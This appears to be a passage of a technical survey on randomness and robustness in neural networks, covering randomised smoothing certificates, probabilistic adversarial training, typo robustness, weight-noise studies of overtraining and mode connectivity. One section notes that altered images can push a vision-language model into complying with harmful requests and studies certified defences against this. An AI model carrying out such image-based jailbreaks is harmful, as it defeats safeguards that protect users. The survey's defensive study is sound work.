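Some researchers want a standard stricter than average accuracy but less strict than withstanding every possible change. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that ordinary training is accurate but brittle, while adversarial training is too conservative. It proposes training a model to withstand most changes within a given range rather than all of them.

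In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) of the University of Warwick modify adversarial training so that the most damaging versions of an image count least. Their method generates a batch of harmful versions of each image and gives each version a weight proportional to e^(−c × loss), where c is a positive number. With c = 1, a version with a loss of 3 gets about 14% of the weight of a version with a loss of 1. This stops training from concentrating on extreme cases that random changes would almost never produce. They prove that their objective is related to a lower limit on probabilistic robustness, and report that the method consistently improves this robustness in experiments.

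The proven limit depends on the lowest loss anywhere in the error set, which training can also change, so raising the objective doesn't guarantee a higher limit at every training step. More importantly, the flat-boundary example shows that a model can have a high probability of withstanding random changes even when a step of 0.23 is enough to cause an error. The standard suits a camera with a grainy sensor better than a system that someone may deliberately attack.

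### Why random changes do harm language models

Typos can lower a language model's accuracy, which is surprising if high dimensions hide errors from random noise, because the model's internal signals consist of thousands of numbers. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights on prompts that had been changed at random without altering their meaning, for example by adding typos or changing the layout. On classification tasks, layout changes lowered accuracy by an average of 17% to 26% of its original value, depending on the model. Typos and other changes to the text lowered it by an average of 3% to 27%. These averages overstate the usual harm, because the researchers kept only tasks on which the changes had reduced accuracy by more than 1%.

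Two of the researchers, Qinghua Zhou and Ivan Tyukin, also worked on the 2024 study, and the new paper addresses the apparent conflict. For any one task, the models' internal descriptions of the prompts varied mainly along four or five directions, so the noise had few harmless directions to spread into. If the boundary is flat and the noise is five times as long as the shortest step that crosses it, about a third of random draws will cross when the noise spreads over five directions, but practically none will when it spreads over 3,072. How well random noise reveals a model's errors therefore depends on how many directions the noise and the data actually use, and the number of values the model handles can be a poor guide to this.

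Zhou and colleagues also found that random changes to a prompt often shift a model's internal signals in a consistent direction, so the average signal from altered prompts differs from the original's. When the model is smooth and the noise is small and averages zero, this shift comes from curvature, like the bend in an image classifier's boundary. A consistent shift can be easier to fix than random scatter because a program can estimate and subtract it.

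They fitted a simple linear correction to the models' outputs using original and altered prompts, without needing the correct answers. For changes of layout, it recovered an average of 93% of the lost accuracy in Qwen, 68% in Olmo and 20% in Llama, though the Llama results varied greatly between tasks. For changes to the text, it recovered between 51% and 66%. The correction usually lowered accuracy on the original prompts, by an average of 1% to 16% of its previous value, so it is most useful when altered prompts are common. The experiments used only random changes, so they don't show whether the correction would help against a deliberate attack.

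### When the noise itself is uncertain

Every estimate of average fragility depends on the noise an engineer chooses. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) points out that methods for measuring probabilistic robustness normally assume the distribution of disturbances is known, which it rarely is. It proposes learning a pessimistic distribution and testing the model under that instead.

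Taleb and Douady explain why the assumption can be so harmful. A bridge or a bank that withstands stress up to some level and collapses beyond it is especially fragile to mistakes about how strong the stress will be. A classifier with a flat boundary 0.23 away from the input has the same weakness. If the engineer tests it at σ = 0.04 but the camera in use produces noise of σ = 0.1, the engineer will expect three mistakes in a billion, but the classifier will make one in a hundred.

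## How can random noise prove that a prediction is stable?

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier from any existing one. The new classifier makes many copies of an image, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, runs the original classifier on all of them, and returns the most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no change to the image below a certain length, called the certified radius, can alter the new classifier's answer, whether the change is random or deliberate.

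The idea came from differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics about people without revealing anyone's data. It adds enough noise to a calculation that changing one person's record hardly changes the probability of any result. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues applied the same reasoning to changes in pixels, and in 2019 they published the first ImageNet classifier with a proven resistance to attack. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a larger radius than theirs, the largest that the votes alone can justify.

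### The theorem and its proof

Suppose the original classifier gives answer A to a share p₁ of the noisy copies, and its second most common answer to a share p₂. The theorem states that the vote returns A for every input closer to the image than

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)].

Programs usually assume that all the copies without answer A agree on a single rival, which is the worst case. Then p₂ = 1 − p₁, and the formula shortens to

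R = σ Φ⁻¹(p₁).

If 90% of the copies get answer A at σ = 0.5, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.64. The radius would be 1.16 with 99% and zero with 50%.

To prove the short version, we can design the worst possible classifier for an image that will move by a known step. The classifier must answer A for 90% of the noisy copies of the original image, but for as few noisy copies of the moved image as possible. It can therefore give the wrong answer in a region that holds 10% of the original copies, and the worst such region is the one that holds the most moved copies. For Gaussian noise, the ratio of moved copies to original copies rises steadily in the direction of the step and stays constant at right angles to it. The worst region is therefore everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the step.

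At σ = 0.5, this wall is 0.64 from the original image, because 10% of the copies land beyond it. If the image moves 0.3 towards the wall, 75% of the copies still get answer A. The vote becomes a tie only when the image reaches the wall. Any other classifier that starts with 90% of the votes for A keeps at least as large a share as this one does after a move of the same size, so the radius of 0.64 holds for all of them.

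Ford and colleagues' formula for the distance to the nearest error gives the same number, but it assumes a flat boundary. In the theorem, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the guarantee holds for any classifier. The vote share alone can't guarantee a larger radius, because a classifier with exactly this flat boundary would change its prediction just beyond that radius.

### Whose stability does it prove?

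The guarantee covers the voting classifier, not the original model. Even when the vote has a large certified radius around an image, the original model may misclassify a slightly altered copy of the image, or the image itself. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply if the model is deployed without voting.

An error that appears on one noisy copy in a billion will escape almost any test, but it also has almost no effect on the vote. This answers the objection, which Sutton and colleagues' experiments support, that random draws can't find rare errors. An attacker could move the image towards such an error, but the same wall argument limits how much that helps. At σ = 0.5, a step of 0.64 can raise the error's share of the copies from one in a billion to at most about one in a million.

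A wrong answer can still get a certificate. For example, a program that always answers "7" would get the largest radius available. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at a radius r, which is the share of test images for which the vote is correct and has a certified radius of at least r.

### Counting the votes

Nobody can calculate the exact vote share of a large neural network, so a program has to estimate it. In Cohen and colleagues' procedure, the program first takes the most common answer among 100 noisy copies as the likely winner. It then draws 100,000 new copies, counts how many get that answer, and calculates a lower limit for the true share at 99.9% confidence. If the limit is above one half, the program puts it into the short formula and returns the answer with its radius. Otherwise it abstains.

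With 90,000 votes out of 100,000 at σ = 0.5, the lower limit is 89.7% and the radius is 0.63, almost the ideal 0.64. With 90 votes out of 100, the limit is only about 78% and the radius falls to 0.38.

The radius is limited even if all K copies agree, because the 99.9% confidence lower limit on the probability of that prediction is 0.001^(1/K), which is below 1. For K = 100,000, it is 0.99993.

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Largest certified radius |
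|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

At the bottom of the table, using ten times as many copies increases the certified radius by only about half a σ, so the practical way to certify a larger radius is to use more noise.

A program that needs only the answer, not a radius, can use far fewer copies. It abstains if the top two answers are too close to separate. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make the program abstain by finding a change, slightly shorter than the certified radius, that brings the vote close to a tie. Abstaining avoids a wrong answer but may still be a problem for a system that has to act.

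### Why the original model needs help with noise

The theorem holds for any classifier, but if the classifier can't recognise noisy images, the correct class will lose the vote. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, report certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, in per cent, for models trained with and without noise.

| Certified radius | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
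|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4 | 63.4 |
| 0.25 | 4.8 | 51.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 41.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 21.8 |

Without noise training, the vote was right less often than a random guess among ten classes would be, partly because abstentions count as failures. On ImageNet, the figures at radius 0 were 0.4% and 56.5%.

The other remedy is to put a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of an ordinary classifier. The theorem applies to the two networks as a single model, so the guarantee still holds, and the classifier doesn't need to have been trained on noisy images. The best denoisers are diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. They learn to turn noise into pictures step by step, but one step is enough for certification.

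Lin and colleagues propose a shortcut that needs neither remedy. It runs the network on the clean image, replaces the network near that image with a linear approximation, and calculates how noise would change the output. They report a certified accuracy of 85.4% at radius 0 for a network trained without noise. But in their own results for ordinary smoothing, a vote over such a network's predictions on actual noisy copies is right only 8.4% of the time, so the shortcut can't be certifying that vote. A linear approximation is reliable only for small changes, and noise of σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 28 on a CIFAR-10 image, so the shortcut's radii are better treated as estimates than as guarantees.

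### The cost in accuracy and time

More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues got these results on ImageNet, using the best of their noise levels for each radius:

| Certified radius | Noise level σ | Certified accuracy (%) | Accuracy of the vote on clean images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49 | 67 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37 | 57 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12 | 44 |

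These radii are small. A change of length 1 can move one colour value from its minimum to its maximum, or move 1,000 values by about 3% of the range. If it is spread evenly over all the values of an ImageNet picture, each value changes by less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an image file. The noise that protects against such a change is far larger, with a typical length of 194 at σ = 0.5.

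Denoisers have improved the accuracy considerably. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports results for a 2023 method by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that combines a diffusion model with a large pretrained classifier. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, the method scored 74.4% at radius 0 and 52.4% at radius 1.

Certification remains slow. It took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds per ImageNet image, and *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 validation images would take more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. *RRISE* instead trains a second network to predict the vote shares directly, and calibrates its predictions so that the resulting radii are valid with high probability. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also proposes certificates that need less computation, but their guarantee holds on average over inputs, not for each one. That may suit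 a company comparing two models, but it is less useful to someone who needs to rely on one particular prediction.

### A different noise level for each image

Some images remain recognisable under strong noise and others don't, so a single σ is too weak for some and too strong for others. But if a program chooses σ for each image, an attacker might change the image just enough that the program chooses a different σ, and the original certificate would no longer apply.

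Sun and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if σ stays constant within the certified radius, and they checked the proof by computer. A separate network chooses σ, and a vote over noisy copies certifies that choice too. The final radius is the smaller of the radii certified for the prediction and for the choice of σ. With 10,000 noisy copies, certification takes 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 14.1.

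The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The results for fixed noise levels come from Carlini and colleagues' method. For the last row, Sun and colleagues also retrained the classifier to suit the chosen levels.

| Noise level | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 4.9 |
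| Chosen for each image | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 6.7 |

The zeros come from the limit on unanimous votes, which is 3.2σ for 10,000 copies.

Sun and colleagues' method beats an earlier one that also varies the noise at most radii, but its advantage over a fixed noise level is narrower than they suggest. A fixed level of σ = 0.5 did better at every radius in the table up to 1.25, and the new method does better only at radii that σ = 0.5 can't certify. On ImageNet, a fixed level of 0.5 was better up to radius 1.5, and a fixed level of 1.0 was better at radius 2 (24.0% against 17.0%). Varying the noise is therefore most useful when one system must cover a wide range of radii. For a known radius, a well-chosen fixed level is simpler and probably as good.

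### Discarding votes breaks the guarantee

Ignoring noisy copies on which the classifier is unsure can make the certificate false, as Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*.

Their simplest example has a single number as its input and noise of σ = 1. The program answers "left" for noisy copies below −1 and "right" for those above 1, and it discards the rest. For an input of −0.1, it answers "left" for 18.4% of the copies and "right" for 13.6%, and it discards 68%. "Left" therefore gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the short formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the true radius is only 0.1, because the example is symmetrical around zero and the winner changes there.

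The error arises because moving the input also changes the share of copies that survive, which the theorem doesn't allow for. Calculating both shares from all the copies, including the discarded ones, corrects this. The full formula then gives exactly the right answer, ½ × [Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136)] = 0.1.

AuditVotes, a published system, made this mistake. It kept only the copies on which the network was more than 90% confident. At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, its calculation gave a certified accuracy of 60.1%, but the corrected figure is 32.0%. The same network with no filter reaches 39.2%. Khilji and colleagues also attacked 128 images, and for 12 of them they confirmed that a change smaller than the claimed radius altered the filtered vote.

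### Large images

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, warn that the largest possible radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of input values n grows. With Gaussian noise, this happens only if the noise level σ shrinks at the same rate, as it does in their graph. Their limit is 5/√n times a distance close to σ√n, so at a fixed σ the limit stays near 5σ however large the image is.

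Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can tolerate more noise. If an image is enlarged to four times its width and height, each original pixel becomes a block of 16, and averaging a block cuts its noise to a quarter. A classifier can therefore handle four times the σ, which gives four times the radius. But a change that looks the same is also four times as long on the larger image, so higher resolution brings no clear gain or loss.

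The method fails in high dimensions when an attacker can change every value a little. A change of 0.03 to each value has a length of 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image and 11.6 on an ImageNet image. Certifying a radius of 11.6 with 100,000 noisy copies would require σ to be at least 3, which is three times the full range from black to white.

Xia and colleagues divide an image into two interleaved halves, hold a vote on each, and add the results. An attacker then has to split the change between two classifiers. If the top class wins the same share of votes on each half as it did on the whole image, the radius grows by a factor of √2, or about 41%. But each classifier gets only half the pixels, so the top class will tend to lose some votes.

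### Models that answer in sentences

Answers can be put to a vote only if they can match, but a language model may word the same refusal in many ways. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a second language model to sort the answers into groups, such as harmful and harmless.

Earlier work had shown that an attacker can alter an innocent picture so that a model complies with the harmful request accompanying it. Seferis and colleagues tested LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images, on such requests. They kept each request fixed, added noise of σ = 0.5 to the picture, and certified the radius within which most answers stay harmless. For one of the four requests they show in detail, most answers were harmful even without an attack, so no radius could be certified.

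With 100 noisy copies, the average radius was about half the average with 10,000 copies and about 60% of the average with 1,000. These ratios are close to those predicted by the limits on unanimous votes, which are 1.50σ for 100 copies, 2.46σ for 1,000 and 3.20σ for 10,000. On four data-centre graphics processors, 100 copies took only 2.8 seconds, compared with about 1.6 seconds for a single ordinary answer, because the processors handle many copies at once.

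The second model sometimes puts an answer in the wrong group. If it mislabels both kinds of answer at the same rate, the true majority is larger than the measured one, so the certificate is still safe. For example, if it mislabels 10% of each kind and labels 80% of all answers harmless, the true share of harmless answers is 87.5%. But if it mislabels 10% of harmful answers and no harmless ones, the same 80% corresponds to a true share of only 77.8%, and the certified radius is too large. Seferis and colleagues' proof assumes equal error rates, which an engineer would need to check.

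The certificate covers changes to the picture but not to the words of the request. For sequences such as text, *AdaptDel* (2025) randomly deletes parts of the input instead of adding Gaussian noise. It runs the model 5,000 times per input, but each run takes less compute because the inputs are shorter.

### A rival that needs no noise

A network's design can also guarantee stability. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, the output never moves further than the input does. Suppose such a network gives a score of 0.8 and its answer changes when the score reaches zero. No input change smaller than 0.8 can alter the answer. Computing this guarantee takes one pass through the network, and the guarantee cannot fail because of unlucky random draws.

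These networks used to perform poorly on large datasets. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built one with two billion weights, using only operations that preserve or reduce distances, such as rotations, shifts and absolute values. On ImageNet at radius 1, it raised the best certified accuracy for this kind of network from 14.2% to 22.4%. The table compares its results with the smoothing results above, in per cent.

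| ImageNet classifier | Clean images | Certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with noise training (2019) | 57 | 37 |
| Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser | 74.4 | 52.4 |
| LipNeXt | 41.0 | 22.4 |

Smoothing still certifies more than twice as many images, but the gap is much smaller on CIFAR-10 at small radii. LipNeXt, trained with extra synthetic images, certified 55.8% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.42 and scored 92.7% on clean images. Smoothing with a denoiser certified 57.0% at the larger radius of 0.5, but scored only 86.6% on clean images.

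Hu and colleagues argue that smoothing is unsuitable for critical security uses because up to 0.1% of its certificates may be false, and that reducing this risk would take many more noisy copies. The second point is weak, because with 100,000 copies in agreement, cutting the risk from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the largest certifiable radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. Their objection to the amount of computation is stronger, because a smoothed classifier needs a vote among noisy copies for every prediction, even when nobody asks for a certificate.

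## What does a small random disturbance reveal about weights and training runs?

Engineers usually modify a pretrained language model by fine-tuning it to follow instructions or by storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory. Either change shifts many of the weights slightly. Adding random noise to the weights takes little compute and gives an estimate of how well the model will keep its abilities after such a change.

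### Longer pretraining, more damage

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, studied OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion weights, whose developers published copies saved at intervals during pretraining. The base model kept improving as pretraining went on. But after fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations for teaching a model to be a helpful assistant, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval and 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions, than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Overall it did about as well as a copy pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of pretraining brought no overall benefit after fine-tuning.

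Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in the larger OLMo-7B, pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. When they fine-tuned OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, its score on that task kept rising with more pretraining, but its scores on some general tests fell.

To look for the cause, they pretrained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text and added Gaussian noise to the finished weights. They set the noise level in proportion to the spread of each weight's random starting values, so models of the same size received equally strong noise. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

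The same noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained for longer. Their loss must also have risen more. A given rise in loss multiplies perplexity by a fixed factor, so it adds less to a model that starts with a lower perplexity, as the longer-trained models did.

With the noise included, perplexity fell at first as pretraining went on, then rose. The rise began after fewer tokens when the noise was stronger.

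Fine-tuning gave the same pattern when every model used the same learning rate, the number that sets the size of each training step. When Springer and colleagues instead tuned the learning rate for each model, as an engineer would in practice, perplexity on web text still eventually rose with longer pretraining for four of the six fine-tuning tasks, and results on the new task eventually got worse for two. A lower learning rate could reduce the damage, but sometimes only by making the model learn less of the new task.

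### How sensitivity outruns learning

Springer and colleagues also prove that this can happen in a very simple network, which multiplies its input by two d × d tables of weights, one after the other. The network is trained to match a fixed linear function, and it learns the function's components one at a time, from strongest to weakest.

Learning a component of strength s lowers the loss by s². But the network stores it as a product of two weights of about √s each, and any noise on one of them gets multiplied by the other. With noise of standard deviation γ on every weight, each new component therefore adds 2dγ²s to the average loss. The net change is

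2dγ²s − s² = s(2dγ² − s).

Suppose d = 100 and γ = 0.05, so that 2dγ² = 0.5. Learning a component of strength 1 lowers the loss by 1 and adds 0.5 through the noise, so the total falls by 0.5. A component of strength 0.2 lowers the loss by 0.04 and adds 0.1, so the total rises by 0.06. Once training reaches components weaker than 0.5, the loss without noise keeps falling while the loss with noise rises. Doubling γ raises this threshold to 2, so the turning point comes earlier, as it did in the experiments.

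### Is the number of tokens to blame?

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, found the same growing sensitivity in models with 20 to 150 million weights, trained on up to 192 billion tokens. Several of them also worked on the first study, so this isn't a fully independent replication. They estimate the damage to the original abilities as

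rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × (distance the weights move)² × (curvature in that direction).

Random noise measures the average curvature over all directions, while fine-tuning moves the weights in one direction, where the curvature may be much higher or lower than average. Noise is therefore an imperfect substitute for fine-tuning, but it is convenient when nobody yet knows what the model will be fine-tuned on.

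If curvature is the problem, pretraining that finds flatter regions of the loss should help. Watts and colleagues pretrained a model with 60 million weights using SAM, which trains against the worst nearby weights. After fine-tuning on computer code, its pretraining loss rose by about 0.1, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary model that had learned the code equally well. They also applied SAM to OLMo-2-1B for only the last 50 billion tokens, after 4 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining. Compared with ordinary training over the same 50 billion tokens, this reduced the decline in general abilities by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics and by 40% when they stored the weights with four bits each.

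The main objection concerns the learning rate, which engineers usually lower towards the end of pretraining. For a single weight w with loss ½hw², where h is the curvature, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηh, so training is unstable if h is greater than 2/η. A high learning rate therefore keeps training out of sharply curved regions, and lowering it lets the model settle into them.

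In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) added Gaussian noise to the weights of saved copies of five language models and measured how far the predictions moved. Two of the models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3-3B, had trained at a constant learning rate for most of pretraining. Their sensitivity to the noise stayed flat during that time, even as they trained on more tokens, and rose sharply when the learning rate fell. The damage from fine-tuning SmolLM3-3B jumped at the same point.

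Rofin and colleagues conclude that the falling learning rate drives overtraining, rather than the number of tokens alone, but acknowledge that their evidence is mostly correlational. Two other studies support them. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, found that storing weights with fewer bits did similar damage to models trained on 10 and 100 billion tokens, and that the damage spiked as the learning rate fell. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion weights without lowering the learning rate. After fine-tuning, these models did better than those whose learning rate had been lowered, even when they had done worse before it.

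The original study's small-model experiments partly address this objection. The learning rate fell to zero in every run, yet sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens. However, a longer run on such a schedule also spends more steps at low learning rates, so the experiments don't fully separate the two causes. The learning rate probably explains much of the effect in large models, and the number of tokens may add to it.

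Some of the damage also depends on how the fine-tuning begins. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B while shifting gradually from the pretraining loss to the new one. This reduced the harm from overtraining, as did mixing some pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. A noise test on the pretrained weights can't measure this part of the damage, because it depends on how engineers later fine-tune the model.

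### Impairing a model by degrees

Much stronger weight noise can partly damage a working model. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) used such noise to imitate aphasia, a loss of language ability that often follows a stroke. They gave the same 175-picture naming test that 88 patients had taken to a version of LLaVA 1.6 with a 13-billion-weight language model.

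They disturbed one of the model's 40 layers at a time. In each test they selected 10% to 100% of the layer's units and multiplied the connected weights by 1 + ε, where ε was Gaussian noise with σ between 1.1 and 2.0. Noise this large reverses the sign of 18% to 31% of the affected weights. The mildest settings lowered the share of correct names by about 5 to 10 percentage points, and the harshest left 10% to 25% correct. With 50 random draws per setting, the model made about 37 million attempts.

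Yang and colleagues tested whether the same pictures are difficult for patients and the model. For each type of response, they ranked the pictures by how often patients gave that response and by how often the model did. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

For correct answers, the correlation was 0.13 without noise and 0.50 across the noisy tests. The noise therefore revealed differences in difficulty that the intact model's answers hardly showed. Semantic errors, such as "dog" for "cat", had a correlation of 0.32. The correlations for errors that sound like the right word, such as "mat" for "cat" (0.11), and for invented words unlike the target (0.08) were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

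The researchers had predicted this split. The model chooses words by meaning but has no stage that assembles them from sounds, so noise shouldn't reproduce the errors people make at that stage. The researchers take the result as evidence that the human brain handles word choice and sound in separate stages.

That conclusion needs more support. The 95% interval for sound-alike errors, about −0.04 to 0.26, overlaps the one for semantic errors, 0.17 to 0.46. The correlation for sound-alike errors reached 0.27 at one layer, although picking the best of 40 layers inflates that figure. Invented words that sound like the target also had a clear correlation (0.35), which the researchers' prediction had left open. When the researchers excluded failures to respond, the type of error that patients made most often on a picture never matched the model's. In four smaller models, the correlation for correct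 answers was only 0.21 to 0.27.

### Random changes that help

A few random changes to the weights can improve a model, although in all the experiments above weight noise was treated as damage. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 1,000 noisy copies of each Qwen2.5 model they tested, from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, by adding Gaussian noise of σ = 0.001 to every weight. They then tested the copies on reasoning problems. Larger models had a larger share of copies that beat the original.

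The improved copies were specialists. A copy that did unusually well on mathematics might do badly on chemistry, and the copies' rankings on different tasks agreed less as models got larger. Gan and Isola describe large pretrained models as surrounded by a "thicket" of task experts.

This is compatible with the finding that noise does harm on average. Pretraining brings the weights close to a minimum of the average loss over all kinds of text, where the slope is nearly zero, but the loss on one task can still slope steeply there. A small random step is as likely to go down that slope as up it, so to first order about half the noisy copies improve on the task. The gains and losses cancel when averaged over many copies, but a program that tests each copy can keep the best ones.

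Gan and Isola used this to build a method called RandOpt. It makes up to 5,000 noisy copies of a model, scores them on a small set of examples, keeps the best 50 and takes a majority vote among their answers. On most tasks it matched or beat standard reinforcement learning with the same amount of training computation, although the vote requires 50 times as much computation per answer. It failed on GPT-2, a very small model, and on models without pretraining.

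Part of the improvement was superficial. In a test of the method on school mathematics problems with a 3-billion-weight model, 19.0 percentage points of its accuracy came from correct answers that the original model had written in a format the checker rejected. Another 12.3 points came from problems that the original model had got wrong.

### Do the gains come from the weights?

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains and then asked whether they required any change to the weights. They left the weights alone and added a random number to each token's logit, the raw score a language model gives every possible next token. Each "copy" had its own set of random numbers, which stayed the same for every step and every question, so it always slightly favoured certain tokens. They then selected the best 50 copies and took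 a vote, as before.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The third column is for a vote over ordinary random answers from the unchanged model, with no selection. The tasks are number puzzles (Countdown), school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and classification of chemical reactions (USPTO).

| Task | One answer, no noise | Vote only | Weight noise, selection and vote | Logit noise, selection and vote |
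|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 92.1 | 91.7 | 90.7 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.4 | 89.8 | 91.9 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 77.7 | 80.7 | 81.3 |
| USPTO | 28.6 | 36.3 | 42.6 | 42.7 |

The weight-noise results used 5,000 candidates, while the logit-noise results used 1,000. When both methods used 5,000, they were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 model-task pairs, and each did better on three of the other six.

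On Countdown, all of the gain comes from voting. Selection matters more on USPTO and for weaker models, where many of the candidates are bad. However, the logit-noise copies did well on USPTO partly because they predicted the most common reaction type more often.

Dufour and colleagues' experiments show that RandOpt's success is weak evidence that better models exist near the pretrained weights, since varied answers, selection and voting give much the same results without changing the weights. Dufour and colleagues don't deny that such models exist. Gan and Isola's counts of individual copies that beat the original are more direct evidence. But a copy can beat the original by fixing its answer format, so the counts don't show how many of these copies reason better.

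### Two copies from one starting point

Researchers can also use noise to test when the outcome of a training run stops depending on chance. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different random order of examples and different random changes to the images, such as crops.

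The two copies usually end up about equally accurate, so accuracy can't show whether they have found the same solution. Frankle and colleagues instead looked at the weights between them. If the copies finish with weights W₁ and W₂, every network on the straight line between them has weights

αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, with α between 0 and 1.

They measured the error at 30 points along this line. The error barrier is the highest error on the line minus the average error of the two copies. They called a network stable if the barrier was below 2 percentage points.

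When copied before any training, only the smallest network, which reads handwritten digits, was stable. For the others, the error between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. ResNet-20, a small image classifier, became stable after 3% of its training on CIFAR-10, while ResNet-50 took 20% of its training on ImageNet. Giving every pair of CIFAR-10 copies a full-length training run made no difference, so the result isn't explained by later copies having less time to drift apart.

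Two networks can compute the same function and still have a barrier between them. For example, the model f(x) = abx computes the same function with a = b = 1 as with a = b = −1, but halfway between them both weights are zero and so is every output. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, also changes the weights without changing the function. The test is most useful for merging two models by averaging their weights, because a high barrier along the line between them can mean the merged model will fail.

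### One changed weight

Frankle and colleagues' copies received different random influences throughout training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed those influences. They trained two copies on the same examples in the same order, and the only difference was a single disturbance to one copy's weights at a chosen moment.

For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, disturbing the weights at the start of training by 0.01% of their size was enough to produce a large barrier by the end, and changing a single weight was also enough. This makes it easier to believe the earlier report that changing one bit led to a very different model. It also means that fixing the order of the examples won't make two runs agree if the hardware rounds differently.

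The same disturbances had much less effect when applied after only 0.5% of training, and halfway through training, only a disturbance 10% the size of the initial weights produced any barrier. The direction of the disturbance hardly mattered early on, but later Gaussian noise had less effect than an equally long step in a direction that training might take. Similarly, random noise on an image has less effect than a deliberately chosen change.

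Larger batches, a wider and shallower network, and a longer warm-up, in which the learning rate starts low and rises slowly, all made training more stable. But no combination that Kwok and colleagues tried removed the sensitivity at the start. The barriers remained even after they reordered the units of one copy to match the other as closely as possible, so the copies probably differed in more than the order of their units. The name "butterfly effect" fits only loosely, because the distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, as it would in a simple chaotic system.

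Kwok and colleagues also disturbed models during fine-tuning, which gives a more independent check on the overtraining result. ResNet image classifiers became more stable with more pretraining, but the language model BERT did not always. On two tasks that involve judging whether one text answers or follows from another, the copy with 2 million steps of pretraining had higher barriers than those with 20,000 or 200,000. OLMo could also become less stable with longer pretraining. A conference poster of the same study, by Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues, reports that extra pretraining also made an image model, a vision transformer, about ten times less stable in fine-tuning. This instability supports Springer and colleagues only indirectly, because it concerns which solution fine-tuning reaches, not how much ability the model loses on the way.

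### Random tokens in the training data

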